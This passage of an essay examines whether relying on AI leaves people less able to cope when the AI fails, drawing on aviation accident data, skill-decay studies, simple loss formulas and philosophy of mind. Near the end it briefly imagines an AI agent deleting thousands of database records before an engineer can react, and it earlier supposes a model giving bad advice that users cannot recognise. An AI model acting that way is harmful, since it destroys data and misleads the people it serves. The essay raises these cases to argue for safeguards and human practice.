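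He's result also suggests another kind of common-cause failure, in which people who share an AI are all wrong together while it is working. In Lee's article, Cheng imagines a market with "only one voice" that follows bad information in one direction. Cheng is less worried about outages, because big financial institutions can switch between competing tools. That is reasonable when the fault is limited to one provider, but less so when it lies in a cloud service that several providers use.

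### When a hospital loses its computers

Hospitals sometimes lose their computer systems without warning, through a faulty update or ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays). Losing an AI service is similar in some ways, because both remove something the whole staff relies on and both can happen while the emergency department is full.

When a hospital's computer systems fail, it loses its records along with any machine advice. A doctor may no longer be able to see a patient's allergies, current medicines or last blood test. Practice wouldn't help her recall these details about a stranger, so she needs a paper copy. If more patients died during such a failure, that would mainly be evidence of how much care depends on records and communication. To learn about dependence on machine reasoning, researchers would need to study hospitals that lost only their diagnostic software.

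The comparison is more useful for organisations than for individuals. If a hospital lost its computers, slow paper ordering, delayed test results and diverted ambulances would put pressure on neighbouring hospitals, which may have working computers but no spare beds. An AI outage could similarly shift work from firms that lost their service to those still running.

### Withdrawal by decision

A regulator or developer can also stop an AI service deliberately. Italy's regulator did this over privacy, and in 2026 developers suspended models and paused some uses for safety reasons. Users may get some notice, which lets them finish urgent work or arrange cover. But a deliberate withdrawal can last much longer than a technical fault, so users who would postpone work during a three-hour outage need another plan for a four-week ban.

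Rival services may stop too. If one developer finds that its model behaves dangerously, others may check their own models and find the same problem, or a regulator may restrict all the models. Firms that bought a second service in case of technical faults could then lose both for the same reason.

Such a withdrawal might still improve people's decisions. Suppose a model has begun to give bad advice that its users can't recognise, and its developer takes it offline. The users work more slowly, and some struggle, but they stop acting on the bad advice. Counting only the work they finish would miss this benefit.

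## Does dependence on AI make crises worse? The argument premise by premise

When a developer withdraws a model that has been giving bad advice, its users may decide better in some cases and cope worse in others. Whether dependence on AI makes crises worse is partly a matter of adding up such gains and losses. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Habitual use of AI lowers people's unassisted ability.
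2. AI will sometimes be absent, wrong or out of its range in critical events.
3. When that happens, the outcome turns on unassisted people.
4. The resulting harm outweighs what AI gains elsewhere.

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which classifies the risks of working with AI, connects the first premise with the third. It argues that people who hand complex reasoning to AI lose the chance to practise and become less able to notice problems or intervene when the AI fails.

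The first three premises are enough to conclude that a particular crisis will go worse if the AI fails and the people responding have come to depend on it. We also need the fourth premise to conclude that people would do better in crises overall without AI.

### Does habitual use lower ability?

The best support for the first premise is that pilots made basic errors in procedures they no longer carried out, and that students and programmers learned less when a chatbot gave them answers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also cites an OECD review. In several of the studies reviewed, people did better while they had generative AI but had no advantage once they lost it, and sometimes did worse. Only the results where people did worse support the premise, because the others show that performance fell when the AI was removed but not that depending on it had done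 any harm.

Critics can object that this evidence mostly covers beginners and short periods, while many people who handle emergencies are experts. Surveys don't resolve this objection. Heavier users of AI tend to score lower on critical thinking, but this may be because people who find reasoning difficult use AI more. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* accepts that such surveys do not establish skill decay. Some people, such as the call-centre workers, even get better at working alone after using AI.

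A defender can reply that the argument works without a general decline, as long as the people on duty are worse at the particular things an emergency requires, which often include remembering a procedure without a prompt. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that cognitive harms are hard to identify early, so the lack of clear evidence about experts is only mildly reassuring. The premise is well supported for rarely used procedures and for people who learn with AI, but it is still a guess for the judgement of experienced professionals.

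### How often AI fails when people need it

Hardly anyone would deny the second premise as worded, because no service works all the time. But "sometimes" could mean one emergency in five or one in ten thousand, and the argument is much stronger if it means one in five. Let *q* be the share of critical events in which the AI fails the person relying on it.

A service's average downtime is a good estimate of *q* only if its failures are independent of emergencies. If they are, an AI that is down 1 percent of the time will be down in about 1 percent of emergencies. But if a quarter of emergencies come from storms that also cut the network connection, the AI will be unavailable in at least 25 percent of emergencies.

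Storms are only one possible shared cause. A cyberattack can hit a hospital and the AI its doctors use. A new disease can fill the wards with patients unlike any in the AI's training data. If a fault in a widely used model caused the emergency, the developer may have to withdraw the model to stop the harm. There is no good estimate of how common these shared causes are.

AI has been improving, including in environments it has never seen, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. Further improvement should lower *q* by reducing wrong answers, but it would not solve the problem of power cuts. People may also start to use better AI in harder situations, where it fails more often, so *q* could stay the same or even rise.

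*q* is also easy to miscount. Suppose 100 dangerous faults arise in a power network in a year, and an AI corrects 90 of them before anyone notices. The other ten become emergencies, and in five of those the AI had failed. An investigator who looks only at the emergencies will miss the AI's 90 successes and find that it failed half the time, although it failed in only 5 of the 100 faults. A company deciding whether to use the AI at all should count all 100 faults. But an engineer who answers the emergency phone needs to know the failure rate among emergencies, because she will be working without good advice in half of them.

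### When something other than a person takes over

The third premise depends on a person being the fallback, but sometimes an automatic shutdown is enough. A faulty lift stops, and the passengers wait for a technician. Someone still has to solve the problem, but she has time to look things up and call for help, so she needs less skill.

This only works where stopping is safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a surgical robot that switches itself off may leave a patient bleeding. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected automatically when it lost reliable airspeed readings, leaving the pilots to fly by hand.

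A second AI is another possible fallback, but it may be wrong in the same cases as the first. Developers train many models on overlapping data and in similar ways, so some shared errors are likely, though how many has to be measured. A much simpler program that checks for a few dangerous conditions might be a better backup, because it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the first AI.

When two systems disagree, a capable person still has to decide which one to follow. She is better off than someone with a single wrong answer, though, because the disagreement shows that there is a problem.

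People can also stop being an independent check on the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on working with AI, describes a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues. In that study's model, people who work with an AI can unknowingly lose knowledge that the AI lacks. For instance, a nurse may know that a nearby factory uses a chemical that causes odd symptoms. If she gradually comes to judge cases just as the AI does, she may remain good at her job on average but be no help with the cases the AI gets wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) raises the same concern about teams, whose members may all receive the same misleading recommendation from a shared model.

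The word "unassisted" in the third premise is also inaccurate when the AI is still running but giving wrong advice. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which people chose chess moves, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. In one group, the AI's quality fell from 80 to 20 percent after 20 of the 30 decisions. The share of good final moves fell from 69.6 percent in the ten decisions before the change to 20.8 percent in the next five, then rose to 32.8 percent in the last five. Among the players whose earlier results Liu could use for comparison, only about 8 percent returned to at least 90 percent of their earlier level. The moves players chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable decline, so they had not become worse at chess.

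Some of that fall came from losing good advice, and would have happened even if the players had ignored every bad suggestion. Two other experiments in Liu's analysis avoid this problem by comparing people's answers to the same questions before and after they saw wrong advice. Among 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, accuracy on those questions fell from 51.0 to 43.9 percent. Among 244 people judging art, it fell from 51.2 to 34.0 percent. Both groups would have done better on those questions without AI. Simply distrusting AI is a poor remedy, because the people in the art experiment who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

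The third premise therefore holds in fewer cases than it first appears to. It is most convincing when an AI stops abruptly, the process can't safely stop with it, and no separate system is available. When the AI is wrong but still running, the outcome depends on people's skill and on whether they use that skill.

### What airline accident rates can show

The fourth premise is hard to test with AI because people have not used it for long. Airlines have increasingly automated flying since the 1950s and keep good accident records. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides passenger and cargo jets into four generations.

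| Generation, and when it entered service | What it introduced | Fatal accidents per million flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, from 1952 | Early automatic flight systems | 2.45 |
| 2, from 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic thrust | 1.11 |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, warnings of nearby terrain | 0.14 |
| 4, from 1988 | Computerised controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

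The rates are ten-year averages, which run to 2025 for the third and fourth generations but end much earlier for the first two, when few of those aircraft were still flying. Accident rates have continued to fall across the whole fleet. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate was 60 percent lower in 2016–2025 than in the decade before, and the rate of all accidents was 35 percent lower.

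These figures show that the combined improvements in aviation outweighed whatever harm pilots' dependence on automation did. They are strong evidence against the general claim that heavy automation must make an activity less safe.

But we can't tell from the record how much of the improvement came from automation. Even Airbus, which sells most of the fourth-generation aircraft now flying, gives much of the credit to regulation, training and safety culture. The comparison between the third and fourth generations is the fairest, since both were flying in the same ten years, but the older aircraft may differ in maintenance, routes and airlines. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counts for 2025 involved third-generation aircraft. One collided with a military helicopter, one lost an engine during take-off, and one left the runway and killed two people in a ground vehicle. The first two accidents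 probably had little to do with how much the pilots relied on automation.

The numbers are also very small. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, and points out that a single accident moves the global figures. The crash of an Air India Boeing 787, a fourth-generation jet, killed 260 people in June 2025, but both manufacturers leave it out because investigators have not yet classified its cause.

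An accident rate also combines how often emergencies arise with how well crews handle them:

accidents per million flights = emergencies per million flights × share of emergencies that end in an accident

Suppose, using invented numbers, that automation reduces emergencies from 100 to 20 per million flights, but the share that end in an accident rises from 1 to 3 percent because pilots are out of practice. Flying would be safer overall, with accidents falling from 1 to 0.6 per million flights, even though each emergency would be three times as likely to end in an accident. The airline safety record fits this scenario and one in which crews now handle emergencies better than before equally well.

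We also can't tell from aviation's safety record how many accidents better-practised crews would have avoided in the same aircraft. Airline pilots still practise handling failures in simulators, so an office that introduces AI and stops training its staff can't assume it will get the same results.

### Adding up the gains and losses

The fourth premise is a claim about totals, so it helps to write the totals out. As before, *a* is performance with AI and *u* is a practised person's performance without it, here only in the critical events where the AI works. In the events where the AI fails, let *u*′ be the performance of a practised person who has no AI, and *d*′ that of a person who depends on it. Out of all critical events, the share handled well is:

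- (1 − *q*)*u* + *q* *u*′ for practised people without AI
- (1 − *q*)*a* + *q* *d*′ for people who depend on AI

Subtracting one from the other shows that AI with dependence beats no AI when

(1 − *q*)(*a* − *u*) > *q*(*u*′ − *d*′)

The left side is what people gain from AI when it works, and the right side is what they lose through dependence when it fails. With invented values of *a* = 0.95, *u* = 0.80, *u*′ = 0.60 and *d*′ = 0.30, the gain is 0.15 in each event where the AI works, and the loss is 0.30 in each event where it fails. Because the loss is twice the gain, the total gain exceeds the total loss only if the AI works more than twice as often as it fails, which means *q* must be below one third.

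A third option is to use AI and keep people in practice. If practice brings them up to *u*′ when the AI fails, they handle (1 − *q*)*a* + *q* *u*′ of the events well. The table compares all three options per 100 critical events, both when the AI fails rarely and when it fails often.

| Option | Handled well if *q* = 0.05 | Handled well if *q* = 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, in practice | 79.00 | 72 |
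| AI, out of practice | 91.75 | 69 |
| AI, in practice | 93.25 | 81 |

With *q* at 0.05, the fourth premise is false by a wide margin. Out of every hundred events, people who depend on AI handle almost 13 more well than people who never use it. Keeping them in practice adds another 1.5, before accounting for the resources that practice requires. With *q* at 0.40, the harm from dependence outweighs the AI's benefit. Giving up the AI would still be a mistake, because people who use it and stay in practice do best.

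So the first three premises support keeping people in practice, but not rejecting AI. Showing that AI saves lives overall would answer the case for rejecting it without weakening the case for practice. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) takes a similar view. It recommends tracking people's unaided ability over months of AI use, and treats rising assisted output combined with weakening unaided performance as a sign that people are losing the skills they would fall back on without AI.

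The estimate that practice saves 1.5 events per hundred is probably too high if many of the failures are wrong answers from the AI. Practice can't fully restore people to *u*′ in those cases, since even experienced dermatologists gave up correct answers. If practised users of a misleading AI handle 0.45 of the events well, halfway between *d*′ and *u*′, practice saves 0.75 events per hundred.

Practising without AI can do more harm than the dependence it prevents if people practise during critical events. Suppose an organisation switches off the AI in one critical event out of five, chosen at random, to keep its staff in practice. It then loses 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.0285, or almost 3 events per hundred, and saves only 1.5. Practising on exercises or low-stakes work avoids that loss, though it still takes time and money.

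These sums also assume that the number of critical events stays the same, so they understate the value of an AI that prevents emergencies and overstate the value of one that causes them.

### If rarer failures mean less practice

In the formula, *q* and *d*′ are separate numbers, but *d*′ may fall when *q* falls. An AI that seldom fails gives people few occasions to work without it, as Bainbridge noted about automation in general.

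Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model of this. In it, human capability *H* and the share *D* of tasks that people delegate to AI both run from 0 to 1. Capability changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *β**H**D*

The first part is learning, which is faster when people do more tasks themselves (a high 1 − *D*), already have some skill to build on, and still have room to improve. The small number *ε* allows someone with no skill to start learning. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. In a second equation, delegation grows when the AI is more capable than the person and when other people delegate too.

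The result is a feedback loop in which people delegate, get worse, and so have more reason to delegate. In simulations that rated AI from 0 to 1, average human capability was 0.594 with an AI rated 0.85, but only 0.162 with an AI rated 0.90. Periodic AI failures raised human capability 2.7-fold because they forced people to practise.

These figures come from a model with weak foundations. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues chose the forgetting rate to fit a single published result. Two of these results were the Polish colonoscopy study, which may not show lost skill, and the Turkish school experiment, which measured skill that students never gained. For pilots, they treated the share who failed a task as the share of ability lost. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit was good, but much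 else changed in those countries' schools over the same two decades. The learning equation depends only on current skill, so it treats an expert who has forgotten a procedure like a beginner who never knew it, although people usually relearn faster than they first learned.

Even if the collapse is real, it doesn't make the fourth premise true. With the invented numbers used earlier, a better AI might cut *q* from 0.05 to 0.01 but leave people completely helpless without it, so that *d*′ falls from 0.30 to 0. The loss from dependence, *q*(*u*′ − *d*′), would then fall from 1.5 to 0.6 events per hundred, because each failure does twice as much harm but failures are five times rarer. With these numbers, using AI still beats having no AI whenever *q* is below one fifth, even if people are completely helpless when it fails.

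### When some failures cost more than others

So far, every critical event has counted the same. But the events in which AI fails might be the worst ones, such as a regional blackout or an epidemic of a new disease. Suppose mishandling one of them costs *s* times as much as mishandling an event in which the AI works. AI with dependence then beats no AI when

(1 − *q*)(*a* − *u*) > *s* × *q*(*u*′ − *d*′)

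With *q* at 0.05 and the other invented numbers unchanged, the left side is 0.1425 and the right side is 0.015 × *s*, so they are equal when *s* is 9.5. If failures in those events are ten times as harmful, people who depend on AI do slightly worse overall than people who never use it, and the fourth premise becomes true.

The case for practice gets stronger much sooner. At *s* = 10, keeping people in practice prevents the equivalent of 15 ordinary failures per hundred events instead of 1.5. That difference might easily justify monthly exercises that an organisation could not otherwise justify.

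Higher stakes can support rejecting AI only if nobody can keep up the practice or if the AI misleads even practised people. If practice restores people to *u*′, using AI and practising is better than having no AI, however large *s* becomes, because practised users do no worse when the AI fails than people who never had it. But if wrong advice pulls practised users down to 0.45, for example, they lose 0.15 in each failure compared with people who have no AI. Rejecting the AI is then the best of the three options once *s* exceeds 19.

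Unequal stakes can also favour AI. If AI helps most in the most serious cases and fails mostly in minor ones, *s* is below 1, and the arguments for rejecting AI and for practice are both weaker.

Harm also depends on timing, which no single value of *s* captures. Fifteen mishandled emergencies in one night can do more harm than fifteen spread over a year, so a common-cause failure should count for more than the sum of its separate events.

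### If a tool can be part of the mind

The comparison rests on a distinction between a person's own ability and what she can do with a tool. Some philosophers reject this distinction. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that things outside the head can be part of a person's thinking if they play the right role in it.

Clark and Chalmers use the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her imagination or press a button to turn it on the screen. Turning it in her imagination takes about a second, while turning it with the button takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently.

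Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs with a story about two people going to a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. They claim that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

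If they are right, someone who always has an AI at hand may not have lost an ability when she stops exercising it in her head, because the ability has moved into a larger system that includes her brain. Measuring her without the AI would be like testing Otto without his notebook, or Inga after a blow to the head.

Clark and Chalmers address the worry that a tool is too easy to separate from its user. They reply that brains also lose abilities temporarily, in sleep or drunkenness, and that a tool counts as part of the mind if it is generally there when the person needs it. But they concede there might be a problem if Otto's notebook were often missing when he could use it. *q* therefore matters to the philosophical question too, because an AI that works on quiet days but fails in a large share of emergencies would be a poor candidate for part of anyone's mind in an emergency.

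A chatbot also fits Clark and Chalmers's other conditions less well than a notebook does. Otto wrote down the address because he had once accepted it, whereas a chatbot's answer may be new to its user. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief has to meet this condition. Otto also accepts what he reads automatically. A person who automatically accepts an AI's answers comes closer to meeting the conditions for an extended mind, but she has no protection when the answers are wrong. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto whose notebook has the wrong street in it. In their view, the twin has a false belief, and he acts on it by walking to 51st Street.

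Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, also start from the view that minds can extend into tools, but they still argue that generative AI risks diminishing students' own cognitive activity. So a person can accept that view without welcoming every tool.

The extended mind theory gives no reason to expect that people will cope better when the AI fails. If the AI is part of a person's mind, an outage temporarily removes that part. Clark and Chalmers themselves say that taking away the external part lowers a person's competence, just as removing part of her brain would. They also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. The theory therefore changes what we call the loss, and perhaps who is to blame for it, but it doesn't change *a*,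 *d*′ or *q*.

### Depending on those who know more

Another objection is that people do lose abilities when they rely on AI, but that this is not a fault. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it, if one has good reason to think an expert has that evidence. He pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. A patient who insisted on working out her own diagnosis would usually be less rational than one who trusted a good doctor.

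Other philosophers accept this kind of reliance only if the person can judge the source. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, argued in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that listeners should assess whether a speaker is trustworthy before believing them. Hardwig's view is closer to hers than it looks, since he also requires a good reason to think that the expert knows.

An AI's track record can be a weaker reason to trust it in an emergency. A doctor who has seen an AI give hundreds of correct diagnoses has good reason to trust it with an ordinary patient, but much less reason if the patient has a disease that was unknown last month. To depend on the AI rationally, she has to recognise that this patient is different, and that may require some of the knowledge she has stopped using.

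One person's dependence also differs from everyone's. When a patient depends on a surgeon, the surgeon can still operate. If surgeons come to depend on an AI in the same way, the profession may lose the skill even though each surgeon is acting reasonably, and a patient who asks for a second opinion gets the same AI's view again.

Judging advice usually takes less skill than doing the work, so an organisation might reasonably let its staff give up part of a task and keep only the ability to recognise a bad answer. That would give them some protection against an AI that is wrong, but it wouldn't help when the AI is down and somebody has to do the work.

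## Keeping people able to decide without AI

The preparation people need to do the work alone depends on what is likely to go wrong. Regular practice helps an engineer remember a procedure, but it won't show her that the AI left an error out of this morning's summary. A second AI provider helps during an outage, but not when someone believes a wrong answer. Researchers have tested only some of the remedies, and not all of those worked.

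### Practice against fading skill

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This would keep up their skill and give them a fresh picture of what the process is doing. If that idea seemed laughable, operators would have to be given simulators instead. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. If a fault shows up only in how the readings change over time, the simulator has to reproduce those changes.

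Aviation regulators recommend that pilots practise flying by hand, both on ordinary flights and in training for emergencies. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), an alert to airlines, encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) lists manoeuvres that the agency had recently added to required training, including stall recovery and hand flying without reliable airspeed, which the crew of Air France 447 had needed.

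The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives more detailed, non-binding guidance. It recommends regular evaluation of pilots' hand flying and states that pilots should be able to fly by hand at any time, even for an entire flight. Long flights carry extra pilots who take turns at the controls, so it also recommends making sure that each pilot gets enough practice.

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, is more cautious. According to its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. EASA recommends that airlines choose the conditions for hand flying carefully and use flight data to check whether it makes flights less precise. Mistakes made while practising on a real flight could endanger passengers.

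None of these documents reports whether pilots at airlines that encourage hand flying cope better when automation fails. Researchers could compare European airlines with different policies, though they would have to account for differences in routes and training.

Practice also has to cover the skills that fade. Most of the 747 pilots in the NASA simulator at least sometimes turned off the autopilot, but they were weakest at navigating and keeping their place in a procedure. An exercise the FAA suggests would help more. Pilots fly by hand from 20 miles out to a runway they can see, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers, so they have to plan the descent themselves. Similarly, a programmer who types out a change an AI planned gets little practice at planning one.

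### How often people need to practise

Werfelman (2015) explains in *Use It or Lose It* that the 1971 experiment on instrument flying helped regulators set rules on recent experience. US pilots can legally fly by sight after almost two years without flying, as long as they carry no passengers. The limit for instrument flying, which demands more cognitive skill, is six months. This stricter limit fits the evidence that cognitive skills fade faster, but the experiment found a significant decline after only four months.

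A rule requiring recent experience can also leave out the skill that matters. The 747 pilots flew constantly, but none had recently practised navigating by radio beacon. The FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

The evidence is better for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues randomly assigned health workers to practise every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58 percent of those who practised monthly performed excellent CPR, compared with 26 percent of those who practised every three months. The monthly group also practised more in total, so the benefit may not come from the spacing alone. CPR is also a short physical routine, so the right interval for practising diagnosis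 or debugging may be different.

An organisation can estimate how often its staff need to practise working without AI by giving them unannounced tests, also without AI, at different intervals after their last practice. If they fall below the standard the job requires, it can have them practise more often.

### AI-free work in medicine

Doctors could set aside some cases to do without AI, as pilots do with hand flying. But the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study already did almost half of their examinations without the software, and their unaided detection rate still fell. Either AI did not cause the fall, or that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

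Working without AI can also harm patients. Detection was higher with AI in the US trial at veterans' facilities, so doctors who switch it off for practice may miss growths they would have found with it. They could instead search the bowel first without AI and then again with it, but the examination would take longer. Radiologists can practise on old images whose correct diagnosis is known, which takes time but puts no patient at risk. No trial appears to have compared these options.

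### Exercises people cannot predict

Someone who rehearses an emergency from a known script practises carrying out the response, but not noticing the problem, working out what it is or deciding what to do, because the instructor has already told her. If the exercise never changes, she may also come to rely on details that will differ in a real emergency, such as the timing of the fault.

In 2018 Landman and colleagues tested less predictable training with 20 airline pilots in a simulator of a light twin-engine aircraft. All the pilots practised the same three problems: an engine failure on take-off, an engine failure on a low pass over the runway, and a rudder failure on a low pass. Ten pilots practised one problem at a time and knew before each run what would fail. The other ten practised the problems in mixed order, and the wind, the timing and the side that failed varied. Their runs came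 in pairs, and before the first run of each pair they knew only that something would go wrong.

The pilots then flew a circuit in which one engine lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. At low speed, the controls could no longer counter the uneven thrust, so a pilot had to land fast or use little power. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. In the predictable group, four pilots lost control in the air, and three pilots added power when the aircraft stopped responding, which made the problem worse.

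The varied training took no more flying time, but pilots were slower to identify faults while practising. An instructor who judged the training by how well each session went might therefore wrongly prefer the predictable version.

The benefit may also be narrow. When the pilots faced a false airspeed reading, which neither group had practised, the two groups did not differ significantly. So the varied training seems to have taught pilots more about uneven thrust, but there is no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. The tests came soon after the practice, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

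The FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises used to test pilots are so familiar and repetitive that they may not reveal a pilot's real skill, and it recommends adding unexpected ones. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. She suggested exercises with rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee may not.

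A team that uses AI could run similar exercises on a copy of its system. The AI might stop working in one exercise, give a wrong diagnosis in another, and work perfectly in a third, so that people don't just learn to distrust it.

Pilots can also learn how to handle the surprise itself. In *Startle Effect Management*, Field, Boland and colleagues (2018) developed a simple technique for pilots to use when startled or surprised, and a session to teach it. Any such technique takes time, so it suits emergencies where a few seconds' pause does no harm.

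### Staying involved and catching errors

People can keep better track of a situation if they leave less of the task to the machine. In the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students with the less automated aid recovered faster when it missed something. But they also intervened more often when they didn't need to, and routine performance is usually worse with less automation.

A compromise is to use automation when people are busy and work by hand when they are not. Bainbridge cites research in which people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. The FAA likewise advises pilots to fly by hand when their workload is low. This approach gives people practice only under easy conditions, so simulator sessions have to cover the busy ones.

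Giving people extra tasks to hold their attention may not work. Bainbridge describes the classic method of making operators log readings, and warns that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Asking an engineer to predict the error rate for the next hour might help more, because she would have to think about what the system is doing.

People can also commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other designs meant to make people think for themselves. Participants used a simulated AI to help them choose which ingredient to replace in a meal. They followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so people might avoid them if they had a choice.

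Committing to an answer first doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. The dermatology physicians and the chess players all did so, yet many of them still switched to a worse answer. Doing so also takes time, which people may not have in an emergency. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

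Recording the answers people give on routine cases before they see the AI's also gives an organisation a running estimate of how well they perform without it. The estimate could be too low if people try less hard because they know help is coming. It could also overstate how well they would perform in an emergency, because routine cases are calmer.

Explanations may not help people recognise an AI's wrong answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The dermatology physicians had a similar problem with sources that seemed to support a wrong answer.

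Bainbridge was stricter, arguing that if an operator has to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must reach them by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if another method is technically more efficient. A language model's written explanation may not meet this condition, because it can be convincing without describing how the model reached its answer. An explanation probably helps most when it makes the answer quicker to check, for example by pointing to the line in the error log where the fault first appeared.

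### When events move too fast for a person

Some failures leave no time for a person to take over. In the earlier stall experiment by Landman's team, surprised pilots took about four seconds just to begin responding. Bainbridge matches the response to how quickly the process can go wrong and how easily it can stop:

| Situation | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
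| Stopping is difficult, and the failure takes only seconds, without warning | Respond automatically, whatever the investment needed |
| Stopping is difficult, but people have slightly more time | Buy time with a thoroughly practised manual response |
| The process can safely wait several minutes | Let the operator work out what is happening and shut it down by hand |

Bainbridge thinks nobody should build a process if it could fail in a way that is too fast for people to handle, too harmful to accept, and impossible for machines to handle reliably.

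People need frequent practice on a realistic simulator to learn emergency responses that give them more time, and their trainers have to understand every category of failure. If a response has more steps than a person can complete in time, the machine must do some of them. People also have to recognise when to use a response. The co-pilots of Air France 447, for example, failed to recognise that they needed the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

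An AI agent working on a company's database could delete thousands of records before an engineer had finished reading the first alert. A simple program that stops the agent after ten deletions would protect the records better than an engineer watching for alerts. It would sometimes stop the agent when nothing was wrong, so this kind of safeguard suits work where an unnecessary stop does little harm.

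### Preparing for an outage

When the AI is unavailable for hours, people need information they can use without it. Bainbridge passes on a suggestion that process plants wire the displays of the most important readings directly to the equipment and use the computer only for the details. An office can keep printed procedures, a list of people to call and a recent copy of its essential records.

These preparations often fail in practice. In *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (2018), Larsen, Fong and colleagues examined 76 reports of safety problems while hospital computer systems were down. In 46 percent of them, the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff had not followed the one it had. Incident reports overrepresent outages that went badly, and they can't show how much a drill would have helped. But a drill can at least reveal that the printed list is out of date or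 that nobody on the night shift knows where it is. The main drawback of a drill is the working time it takes, and managers can learn little about how staff would cope on a busy night from one held on a quiet morning.

Before relying on a second AI provider, a company should find out whether that provider uses the same cloud service as the first and whether it could handle a surge of new users. The company should also occasionally run real work through the second provider to check that its instructions and tools work there.

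Extra staff are expensive, but practice reduces how many an organisation needs. In the earlier invented example, the power company's fault desk has 8 people on each shift and needs to sort 160 reports an hour during an outage to match its old team. The company has to call in 8 more people if everyone is in practice and each person sorts 10 reports an hour, but 15 more if everyone is out of practice and each person sorts 7.

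### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, override a decision and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

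Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The Act does not explicitly require anyone to test how well overseers work without the AI. A court might decide that "necessary competence" includes some unassisted skill, but the Act doesn't specify how much or how to measure it. An organisation could therefore have an overseer who knows how to reject the AI's decision but can't make a good one herself.

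A US committee has recommended that private pilots know how to disconnect their automation quickly and also practise hand flying regularly, according to AVweb's *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*. The Act requires systems to be easy to override and stop, which resembles the first recommendation, but it has no clear equivalent of the second.

### Which skills to let go

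Practice takes time away from other work and from other practice. Pilots who spend an hour practising navigation by radio beacon, for example, have an hour less to practise handling false airspeed readings. Some skills are no longer good enough to be a fallback, however much people practise them, so the organisation needs a second system or a safe way to stop.

An organisation can also let a skill go and bring it back later. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed teaching it in 2015, partly out of concern that an attacker could disable satellite navigation. It could do this because the knowledge still existed and there was time to teach it. This approach doesn't work for skills that are needed immediately in an emergency, such as recovering an aircraft from a stall, because there is no time to relearn them.

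To choose which skills to keep, an organisation can estimate the yearly net benefit of practising each one:

net benefit = *n* × *h* × *g* − *k*

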